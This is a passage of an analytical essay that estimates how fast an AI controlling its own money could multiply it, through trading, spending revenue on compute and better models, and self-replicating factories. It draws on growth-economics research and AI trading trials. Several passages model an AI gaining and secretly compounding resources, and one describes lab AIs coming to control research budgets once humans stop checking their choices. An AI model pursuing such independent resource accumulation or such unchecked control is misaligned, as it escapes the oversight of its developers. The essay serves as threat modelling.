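S is the annual *Sharpe ratio*, μ/σ: the excess return divided by its volatility. Leaving out the risk-free rate gives these doubling times:

| Sharpe ratio | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 5.5 years |
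| 1 | 0.5 | 17 months |
| 2 | 2 | 4 months |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8 weeks |

The Sharpe ratio depends on how good each bet is and how many independent bets the investor can find. If each of N independent bets a year has a ratio of s, together they have a ratio of s·√N, so the growth rate is N·s²/2. An AI with a small edge in a thousand unrelated markets would grow its capital much faster than one with the same edge in ten.

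The formula assumes that the investor knows the true odds, can borrow freely at the risk-free rate and has no effect on prices. An AI that believes its expected excess return is twice its real value will stake twice the Kelly amount, which reduces its growth above the risk-free rate to zero. Even with the right odds, an investor who stakes the full Kelly amount has a 50% chance of losing half its starting money at some point. Staking half as much keeps three quarters of the growth and halves the volatility, so it is safer for an AI that is unsure of its skill.

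An investor must borrow heavily to get the fastest growth from a steady investment. With a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10%, the Kelly stake is ten times the investor's capital, so the investor must borrow $9 for every $1 it owns. If lenders charged two percentage points above the risk-free rate, the extra interest would cut the growth rate from 50% to 32% at that level of borrowing. A sudden 10% fall in the investment would wipe out the investor's capital, and such falls are more common in real markets than under a normal distribution.

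### What a large order does to the price

The assumption that fails most badly as the sum grows is that trades leave prices alone. A large buyer uses up the cheapest offers first and must then pay more, an effect known as *market impact*. *The "double" square-root law* gives the standard formula for it in a 2025 study of Tokyo Stock Exchange data:

I = Y·σ_D·√(Q/V_D)

Under the square-root law, an order moves a stock's price on average by a constant times the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's size divided by daily trading volume. The cost per share therefore rises roughly with the square root of the order's size. An order a hundred times as large costs about ten times as much per share and a thousand times as much in total. Splitting the order and trading more slowly doesn't help, because the average impact doesn't depend on how long the order takes. Sato and Kanazawa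 (2024), in *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, surveyed the whole Tokyo exchange and found that the law held from stock to stock.

Suppose an AI can predict a stock's daily moves well enough to earn 0.5% a day on average before costs. The stock's daily volatility is 2%, its daily volume is $400 million and Y is 1. For simplicity, assume that the price move given by the formula is the whole cost of buying the stock and selling it again.

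| Amount traded each day | Cost | Return after cost | Profit per day | Doubling time at that return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.1% | 0.4% | $4,000 | 8 months |
| $4 million | 0.2% | 0.3% | $12,000 | 11 months |
| $9 million | 0.3% | 0.2% | $18,000 | 17 months |
| $16 million | 0.4% | 0.1% | $16,000 | 33 months |
| $25 million | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | none |

Profit peaks at about $18,500 a day, when the AI trades $11 million. Capital beyond that adds no profit from this trade, so the AI's income levels off at $4.6 million a year. At that rate, reaching $1 trillion would take more than 200,000 years. In the compounding model, the exponent p starts below 1 and falls to zero.

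Better forecasts raise the maximum profit considerably. If the AI could earn 1% a day before costs instead of 0.5%, it could trade four times as much at the most profitable size and make twice as much on each dollar, so its maximum profit would be eight times as high.

*Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) uses falling returns to explain why skilled fund managers rarely keep beating the market. Investors put money into a fund that has done well, and as the fund grows, its manager finds it harder to earn the same return. Money keeps arriving until investors can expect no more, after fees, than they would get by holding the market. The manager is still skilled and collects fees on a larger fund, but that skill no longer raises investors' returns above the market's. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* (Farnsworth, 2025)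 argues that the model mishandles changes in size that come from a fund's own returns. An AI's capital would change only in this way if it reinvested its profits and took no outside money.

The evidence from ordinary funds on whether size hurts returns is mixed. *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?* compares funds just above and just below the cutoffs between Morningstar ratings, where a tiny difference in returns can give a fund a higher rating and so bring in new money. It found little sign that size hurts returns. But moving up one rating changes a fund's size far less than growing from $1 million to $1 trillion would, and a mutual fund that holds shares for months pays for market impact much less often than an AI that trades every day.

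### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, the firm mathematician Jim Simons founded in 1982, has the most impressive long record in human trading. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market* made the fund's returns public. They averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*.

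The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated a return of 63.3% a year from these figures in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* At that rate, $100 invested in 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million, according to The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*. This is consistent with the 66% figure because 66% is the simple average of the yearly returns, while 63.3% is the compound rate, the steady yearly rate that produces the same final sum. After fees, the simple average was 39.2%, according to Voronoi's *Jim Simons' Medallion Fund vs. S&P 500 Returns* (2024). 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026) calls a similar figure, 39.9%, a compound rate, which is probably a mistake. Of Dollars And Data puts the compound rate at 37% for 1988 to 2021.

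Money doubles every 17 months at Medallion's 63.3% annual return before fees, and every 26 months at its 37% return after fees. The return before fees is the better guide for an AI trading its own money, because it would have no manager to pay. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* notes that this figure already allows for trading costs, and that perfect timing of the whole stock market would have earned only 39.8% a year over the same period. Medallion could beat that because it held thousands of short-term positions, and small advantages on many trades can together earn more than perfect timing of a single market.

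Nobody actually turned $100 into $398.7 million, though. Medallion now takes money only from Renaissance's employees, and Cornell noted that it seems to pay out large sums each year to keep its size constant. At Medallion's rate of return, $1 million invested in 1988 would have grown to about $4 trillion by 2018. The fund's actual trading profits since 1988 were about $100 billion, according to The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry*.

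The most likely reason for the payouts is that Medallion's methods cannot use more money. Renaissance's larger funds, which accept outside investors, have done less well. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that two of them gained 21.5% and 10.7% in 2016. Medallion gained 25% that year, even after higher fees and in a slow year for the fund. The larger funds follow different strategies, so size may not explain the whole gap. But if Renaissance knew how to run a much larger fund at Medallion's usual returns, it would have had good reason to do so.

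### Trading contests among AI models

In public tests, AI models have come nowhere near Medallion's record. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the research company Nof1. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) describes the first season, in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency futures for 17 days from 18 October 2025. They were given prices but no news and could borrow up to 20 times their stake. Together, the six lost 28%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22% with only 43 trades, and DeepSeek's model gained 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made 238 trades and lost 57%.

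Luck could easily produce a ranking like that. Midway through the season, two models had more than doubled their money. Ross (*Zero alpha*, 2025) simulated traders who bought and sold at random with similar leverage, and about 10% of the simulations did as well as the leading model. Among six such traders acting independently, there is a 47% chance that at least one does that well. By the end of the season, Ross found nothing to distinguish the models from random traders.

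Seventeen days is also far too short to show whether a trader has skill. Average profit grows in proportion to time, but random variation grows only with its square root, so after T years a trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of S has an expected gain S·√T standard deviations above zero. If the Sharpe ratio is 1, the expected gain is 0.2 standard deviations after 17 days and takes four years to reach two, a common standard of evidence.

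Nof1's next season ran for two weeks from 20 November. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares in four parallel contests, and each model started each contest with $10,000. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their capital. xAI's Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12% across the four contests. In its best contest it made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

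ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) quotes Nof1's founder, who stressed that Grok 4.20 had made money in all four contests. The contests covered the same shares in the same two weeks, so one good call could have counted four times, which makes the result less impressive than profits in four independent contests.

An early version of Grok 4.20 soon traded again and did worse. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Over 57 days and 2,916 trades, every model lost between 16% and 31%. The Grok model was up 15.5% on 6 February but down 20% by 9 March. Losses on Polymarket, a rival exchange, averaged only 1.1% over the last month. The models could choose from all of Polymarket's markets but only from a fixed list on Kalshi,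 which may have helped. Several also traded much less on Polymarket, and one did not trade there at all.

In the largest trial, thousands of copies of one Qwen model traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's 3,505 accounts, which made about 300,000 transactions. The median account lost half its value, and 16% made a profit. Fees were 2.3% per trade, so about thirty trades of the full balance would halve an account even if prices never moved. Users withdrew 92% as much as they had deposited, so the loss per dollar deposited was much smaller than the median account suggests.

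Barton and colleagues also studied a second group of agents, most of which traded with simulated money. In one week in August 2026, 15% of them made a profit, compared with 53% of human amateurs on the same exchange. The agents broke the Kelly rule because their median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets, although volatility varied almost sixfold. A Kelly investor with a constant Sharpe ratio would have borrowed far less in the most volatile markets.

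The most careful attempt to separate skill from luck is *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026). Wang ran six small and mid-size models 91 times through replays of American share trading in 2020, 2022 and 2026, showing them each headline only after it was published. No run had a statistically significant *alpha*, the return left after allowing for movements in the market and in broad types of share. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7 points. Compared with buying or selling a random share from the same industry on the same day, the average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill.

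### Whether a much better forecaster could keep finding markets

These results are weak evidence about an AI that forecasts far better than any current model. Such an AI would have a larger edge in each market, which raises the ceiling on profit there, and it would have an edge in many markets where weaker forecasters have none. It could run a copy of itself for every small company, currency and commodity. To earn $200 billion a year, or $1 trillion in five years, it would need about 43,000 markets like the one in the worked example, or about 5,400 if its edge were twice as large.

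However, the copies would have to make different bets. In the trial with thousands of accounts, 1,544 of the 3,454 active ones bought the same token within one hour. If a thousand copies reach the same conclusion from the same information and bet on it, they move the price as much as one very large bet would.

These trading profits come mostly from whoever takes the other side, and people who keep losing to an unknown buyer will offer worse prices or stop trading. The AI's own orders also push prices towards its forecast, which reduces the profit left to earn. Wang found that an hour after a headline appeared, traders could no longer earn any measurable part of the price move. An AI that reads the news faster than anyone else can profit from each item once, so its income depends on the amount of news, not on its capital. Rival AI systems with equal skill would shorten that hour, and disclosure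 rules for large holdings would help others copy its trades.

Medallion, which kept its edge for three decades, is the best evidence that adaptation can be slow. Secrecy helped, and PWL Capital (2020) says Medallion's employees must accept legally binding secrecy. An AI could probably keep a secret at least as well, so the lack of a public success is weak evidence that no AI can trade profitably. Business Standard reports that Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects that outsiders will not hear for a while when such strategies start working.

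Secrecy protects a trading method only while its orders are small enough to hide. The owners of the Medallion fund had a strong incentive to let it grow, but they kept taking money out. A superhuman forecaster could plausibly turn $1 million into billions within a few years by trading in thousands of markets. Later doublings are much less plausible, because the profit must come from other traders who can see prices moving against them.

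Money that no longer fits into such trades can still go into a broad index of shares, which requires no forecasting skill and can absorb very large sums. According to The 7 Circles, American shares returned 10% a year from 1988 to 2018, a rate that doubles an investment about every seven years.

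## Spending profits on computing power and better AI

Money in an index fund doubles about every seven years. Money spent on computing power could grow much faster, because the same chips can do paid work and help develop a better AI, which can charge more for its work. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already spend money this way, though most of it comes from investors. An AI that controlled its own capital could try to do the same.

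### From revenue to chips and back to revenue

Every step of the loop takes time, and most of them bring in less as the company repeats them.

| Step | Main delay | Why the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue buys chips and electricity | Manufacturing, construction and grid connections | Large orders push up prices |
| Chips run more copies of the AI | Very little once the chips are running | The best-paid work goes first, and extra copies lower the price of the rest |
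| Chips run research experiments | A discovery earns nothing until a product uses it | Researchers try the most promising ideas first |
| Chips train a better model | Months of training and testing | Equal gains in ability need ever larger training runs |
| The better model earns more | Customers must change how they work | Some customers are happy with a cheaper model |

An AI company can order $1 billion worth of chips in a day, but the chips earn nothing until they have a building and electricity. The company must then choose between using them to serve customers, which pays at once, and using them for research, which pays later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly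 produce a model for sale.

Together, companies cannot buy chips faster than the industry makes them. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. A small buyer can grow faster than that for a long time by taking a larger share of the chips, but a buyer that already has a fifth of them can increase its share at most fivefold.

Each additional chip improves the model less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a model gains about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one number, each time its training computation doubles.

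Customers can be slower still. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI companies can sell a great deal to the remaining tenth and to firms that are still experimenting, but customers who see no benefit may not renew.

### Better software on the same hardware

An AI company can also get more out of the chips it already has. If a new algorithm halves the computation a task needs, the company can do twice as much of that task on the same chips as soon as it installs the algorithm.

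Such improvements can be very cheap. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated their cost from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that contributors made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that price, the whole gain would have cost about $900,000. METR considers the figure very uncertain, and experiments on a frontier model cost far more than on a tiny one.

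AI agents have not yet added much to this contest. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 to build on a record set in March 2026, and they made only small contributions. People had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to an apple-picking robot that quickly clears the low branches but may not be able to reach the rest of the crop.

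In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because improvements may get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. They ask when progress would speed up with no extra chips or researchers, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. Suppose one doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes the AI so much better at research that it produces more than one further doubling. Then progress accelerates. If it produces less than one, progress slows down. The condition is

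r · e · c > 1

Here c is how much AI ability rises with algorithmic efficiency, e is the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point, and r is the return to research, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put c at 6.5, equivalent to 4.5 ECI points per doubling of efficiency. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and research inputs have roughly tripled too. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each ECI point increases research effort by more than about 15% (e > 1/6.5).

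They estimate that the figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, and at that rate doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about half. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain in research productivity over the same 16 points.

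Even 9% is probably too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. AI also speeds up the human part of research far more than the experiments, which still need computation. Researchers' salaries have been about a third of the cost of developing models. If their work also accounts for a third of research effort, 9% per point falls to about 3%.

But the threshold is uncertain too. One estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite but don't use, is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, which the 9% figure would exceed. The finding that the loop does not yet sustain itself therefore depends heavily on how much one discounts the fourfold productivity claim. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out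 a rapid and extended acceleration.

The use of AI in research has grown quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. At 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year. The chart measures what OpenAI spends, not what it gets back, so it is weaker evidence of acceleration than its steepness suggests. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers think such use foreshadows full automation, while others consider it a mundane extension of existing software tools.

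Even if a loop started to accelerate, it could stall for lack of hardware. There is evidence that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for large training runs, compared with 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the equation C = min(A, T)·T, where C is ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. On a fixed set of chips, better algorithms increase ability until A reaches T, then add nothing until the company buys more chips.

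Progress can also stall because AI improves only some of the algorithms. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computation falls to 55% of what it was. Further improvements to that process can't bring the total below 50% unless the other one improves too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such efficiency gains to come in spurts.

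Hiring a million AI researchers does not make research a million times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. The usual models assume that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are, which the essay argues is implausible. It still concludes that automated research would probably cause a technological explosion.

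An AI trying to increase its capital may also find that the skills that improve algorithms are not the ones customers pay for. An AI can practise optimising code millions of times because the results are easy to check automatically, but it is not easy to check automatically how well it runs a café or wins a client's trust. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at AI research while its economic value grows slowly, is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

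### Adding money to the loop

A company whose revenue rises can buy the chips that a software loop lacks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback. In *technological feedback*, progress in one field of research speeds up progress in another. For example, better AI software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In *economic feedback*, higher output funds more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

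Two feedback loops that are each too weak to make percentage growth speed up can do so together. Suppose a 1% increase in a company's stock of software raises the rate at which it adds software by 0.5% and the rate at which it adds chips by 0.6%. Suppose also that a 1% increase in its stock of chips raises the rate at which it adds chips by 0.5% and the rate at which it adds software by 0.6%. If only software grows by 1%, the company adds software just 0.5% faster, so software's percentage growth rate falls. If software and chips both grow by 1%, the company adds both 1.1% faster, so their percentage growth rates rise.

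Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research and 5% of the work in other sectors are fully automated. Simulated output reaches infinity within six years. No real economy could do that, but the result suggests that growth would speed up greatly within a few years if the assumptions held. The most demanding assumption is the full automation of software research. The modest 5% for other sectors suggests that the feedback could begin before AI takes over most of the economy.

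Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop also works within a single firm, with its revenue in place of national output. They have not yet estimated the condition for that case, but we can make a rough estimate from their figures. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so *effective compute*, the product of the two, has grown twelve- to fifteenfold. Revenue has therefore grown by about 0.42 of a doubling for each doubling of effective compute.

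Suppose a firm with no outside investors doubles its revenue and uses the money to double its chips. If computation makes up two thirds of its research inputs and the number of human researchers stays the same, its software improves by two thirds of a doubling. Together, the chips and software give 1.67 doublings of effective compute, which raise revenue by 0.7 of a doubling. Because this is less than the doubling that started the round, each round is smaller than the last and growth slows.

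Growth accelerates if the total is above 1, so AI's own contribution to research would have to supply the missing 0.3. If each ECI point adds 3% to research effort, AI supplies about 0.2, and if each adds 9%, about 0.56. The total is then between 0.9 and 1.3. This estimate is crude. The 0.42 may be too high because it assumes that all revenue growth came from better models, although some came from new customers discovering existing ones. The estimate also holds chip prices constant, although the price of a given level of performance has been falling. The range includes both slowing and accelerating growth, so current data are not enough to tell whether an AI company funded by its own revenue would speed up.

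Even an accelerating money loop would probably be slower than a software loop, because every round has to wait for chips, buildings and customers.

### When output can buy workers

In an ordinary economy, output can buy more machines but not more people. Extra machines are worth less and less without more people to operate them, so saving more cannot speed up growth forever. AI that could replace workers would change this, because a company could then buy labour as it buys machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) works out how fast an economy could then grow, and defines explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate.

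Their simplest model has no technological progress at all:

Y = A·L^0.7·K^0.3

Y is output, L is the number of workers, human or AI, K is other capital and A is a constant. The economy saves a share s of its output and divides it between AI workers and machines. If an AI worker costs $15,000, output grows by 30% a year when s is about 20%, an ordinary savings rate for a Western country. The $15,000 figure is based on hardware prices at the time and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so it holds only if AI software uses its hardware as efficiently as the brain does. The growth rate in this model is proportional to the cost of an AI worker to the power of −0.7, so making AI workers ten times cheaper would make growth five times as fast. Growth is exponential, and investment delays of a few years reduce it only slightly.

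Growth can become superexponential when technology also improves. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as A·K^β, where K now includes AI workers as well as machines, and A is the level of technology, which rises with spending on research. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Research has diminishing returns: in the American economy, A has risen roughly with research inputs to the power 0.32, so doubling those inputs has raised A by about 25%. Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is above 1, which requires β to be above 0.68. At that threshold, doubling the machines and AI workers raises output by about 60%, and better technology makes up the rest of the doubling.

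Trammell and Korinek review many models of economic growth and find that faster growth depends more on automating production than on automating research. In almost every model, growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of making goods, including more machines. Automating research alone might not have this effect. An AI company with a superb automated laboratory could therefore still depend for its growth on people elsewhere who build power stations and chip factories.

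### The tasks that people still have to do

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, the difficulty of aligning AI with human wishes, and a preference for goods made by people. They find that many are not quantified, so even a real obstacle might still allow growth of 30% a year. They take regulation seriously but think it would need lasting global coordination to prevent explosive growth. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even.

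The objection easiest to test with arithmetic is that AI cannot do some tasks. Suppose every step of a project must be finished, and people keep doing some of the steps at their old speed.

| Share of the work left to people | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
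| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If people still do a tenth of the work, even an infinitely fast AI makes a project only ten times as fast. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the part of the work that has not improved makes up more and more of the cost as the rest gets cheaper. If automation stopped at 90%, the economy's output would rise once by a large amount and then return to growing at a pace set by its human workers.

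The objection therefore rules out endless acceleration while the set of human tasks stays fixed, but it is much weaker against several years of very fast growth. A tenfold increase in output is more than three doublings, and the limit on output doubles each time the human share of tasks halves. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The main disagreement is over whether it would advance that fast, and nobody knows whether the last few per cent of tasks would take months or decades to automate.

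Tasks that require people would hold back a single AI with capital much later than they would hold back the world economy, because a small, rich buyer of labour can hire workers from the rest of the economy. Leading AI labs have increased their staff two- to threefold a year. A company with 5,000 employees could double its workforce fifteen times before it employed the whole American labour force of about 165 million. It would run out of experienced chip engineers long before that, and hiring more people does not speed up work that must be done in sequence.

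### A forecast from 2023

The best-known attempt to estimate the timing of this loop is Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. It estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely. "Readily" means that firms could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority.

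Davidson guessed that training AI that can do all the tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. He estimated how long effective compute would take to grow that much. With human effort alone, a simple calculation gave eight years and a more careful one about twelve. Letting AI automate part of the research and raise investment cut this to about five. When he ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was three years, and 80% of the results lay between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

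Some of Davidson's inputs have turned out too low. His simple calculation had effective compute growing about fivefold a year at first, while the trends that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply twelve- to fifteenfold. At that pace, a ten-thousandfold increase would take about three and a half years even without further acceleration. Davidson also wrote that algorithmic efficiency was doubling about once a year. Later estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and most are above twofold. The 1.5-fold estimate is for small training runs, and the estimate for the largest runs is 2.5-fold. The median run of Davidson's model did not reach full automation until 2043, and faster growth in these inputs would bring that date forward.

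The three-year interval remains untested because nobody has established that AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson acknowledged two omissions that matter more now than they did then. The model leaves out training data, which some researchers believe accounts for most algorithmic progress, and the time between developing an AI and putting it to use. Davidson's personal estimate allowed for such delays, which kept the median at three years but raised the upper end of the range to 20 years. In a forecast of money rather than ability, this delay may be the most important part, because an AI earns nothing until someone uses it.

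### Whose money it is

Cunningham and colleagues note that most of what AI labs spend comes from investors rather than customers. This speeds up the loop, because investors can fund chips for a promising model before it has earned anything. But if investors lost confidence, the purchases could stop while the models were still improving.

Executives and boards decide how much to spend and which models to train. Within those limits, AI agents make more of the small decisions each month. When an agent chooses which experiment to run next, it directs some of its developer's computing power. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in a test of AI research decisions in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. If researchers come to approve such choices without checking them, the AI will in practice control the research budget.

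An AI outside a lab, with $1 million of its own, could use only part of the loop. It couldn't afford to train a frontier model, so it would have to rent copies of someone else's, improve the software around them and wait for the next release. Its capital would grow only if each copy earned more than it cost to run, which few agents have managed so far. An AI inside a lab already works with the chips, the research code and the model itself, and can use its employer's money to improve all of them.

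## Factories and robots that build more of themselves

An AI that controls capital still needs people and companies to sell it land, machines, electricity and labour before it can build factories or robots. The quickest way to get a factory is to buy one that already runs. Denain and Rivière found in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, that converting an American car plant to a new product takes 6 to 10 months. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if cost doesn't matter, and two years or more in most Western countries.

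An AI that buys an existing factory gains capacity without adding to the world's total. As with chips, this matters little until the AI owns a large share of an industry. It can then grow only as fast as suppliers can make new machines, however much money it has. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, models the American economy after full automation. In this model, investing more than about 70% of output does not speed up growth, because the industries that make machines and metal are already expanding as fast as they can.

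An industrial explosion would start slowly for the same reason. The research organisation Forethought described how one might unfold in *The Industrial Explosion*, a May 2025 note that it calls rough. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers first, then run factories without them, and finally build with very small machines.

### Directing human workers

AI will probably be able to manage a factory before robots can do all the work in it. Workers could wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that the AI could advise each of them while they work and use the recordings to improve the whole process. Forethought estimates that workers would become twice as productive, that better organisation would make firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs that AI now does. Multiplied together, these gains would raise physical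 output twelvefold, which Forethought rounds down to tenfold and thinks could happen within a few years.

The first two gains are based on data. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker, and that the best firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. The doubling of the manual workforce is a guess. A reader of Forethought's note on the forum LessWrong pointed out that manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there are too few office workers to double the manual workforce.

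Multiplying the gains is also doubtful, because the best firms do well partly by employing good workers and owning better machines. Binder's series uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread comes from things an AI could supply, such as good management, so better organisation would raise output by about a sixth, not threefold. A tenfold rise would also need far more steel, electricity and machinery, which advice to workers can't provide. Tenfold is therefore probably much too high.

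Even the full tenfold gain would be only 3.3 doublings. Spread over five years, that would be one doubling every 18 months, and the doublings would then stop because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

### How long the first robot doubling would take

In the second stage, a group of AI-directed factories would make the parts, machines and robots for more such factories, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought estimates in two ways how quickly the group could double in size with today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI.

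The first estimate starts from American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought's text misprints the trillions as billions, and its summary table inverts the ratio.) If all that value were spent on more buildings and equipment, it would take 2.1 years to pay for a second set. Wages are roughly half of the costs, but Forethought thinks factories without people would more than make up for this by running day and night. It then assumes that AI management would make the factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the payback time to 6 to 12 months.

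The second way starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and can do any manual job. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. The robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year, and it pays for itself in five months.

Forethought gives two reasons why a five-month doubling time is too fast. First, the $100,000 price includes only a small charge for the factory, which the manufacturer expects to use for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, each new factory has to earn back its cost in about one year, so the charge per robot rises tenfold. Second, building factories faster costs more, and doubling in five months would require finishing them within weeks instead of the year or two they take today. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of two years, so Forethought raises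 its estimate to between one and two years. It then halves that estimate, assuming that half the cost of a robot currently pays for human thinking that AI could do almost for free.

A simple calculation shows that the payback time rises from 5 months to 13 if the factory charge makes up a fifth of the robot's price. The charge would have to make up the whole price for the payback time to reach two years. Forethought's range therefore allows for more than the first objection requires, which leaves some room for the cost of hurrying.

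Forethought treats payback time as doubling time, but plant whose output goes straight into more plant doubles in about 70% of its payback time.

| Calculation | Payback time | Doubling time with continuous reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| American manufacturing as it is | 2.1 years | 17 months |
| The same, with plant 2 to 4 times as productive | 6 to 12 months | 4 to 9 months |
| Robot at its current price | 5 months | 3.5 months |
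| Robot, allowing for new factories and hurried building | 1 to 2 years | 8 to 17 months |
| The same, with AI replacing human thinking | 6 to 12 months | 4 to 8 months |

The last column assumes that new factories and robots start work immediately. As with AI copies, a half-year delay lengthens a doubling time of about eight months to almost twelve months. Forethought's two omissions roughly cancel out, and a doubling time of about a year is a fair reading of its estimates if AI doubles the productivity of the factories and robots.

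That productivity gain is the weakest part of the first estimate, because it comes from the same reasoning as the tenfold gain from directing workers. Without that gain, the half-year wait gives a doubling time of 21 months. If the plant also wears out at 8% a year, the doubling time rises to just over two years. Forethought is inconsistent about the doubling time, since it ends its appendix by putting the first doublings "on the order of a few years".

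The second estimate assumes a robot that nobody can buy yet, and millions of such robots would probably each earn much less than $240,000 a year.

### Counting every industry

Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and transport from other industries, which have to grow too. In an example from Binder's series, a $30,000 robot does work worth $30 an hour around the clock and pays for itself in six weeks. But robots cannot double in number every six weeks for long if the supply of steel and power takes a year to double.

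Binder therefore uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. For an economy in which all industries grow together at rate g, the calculation is

x = A·x + W·x + g·B·x

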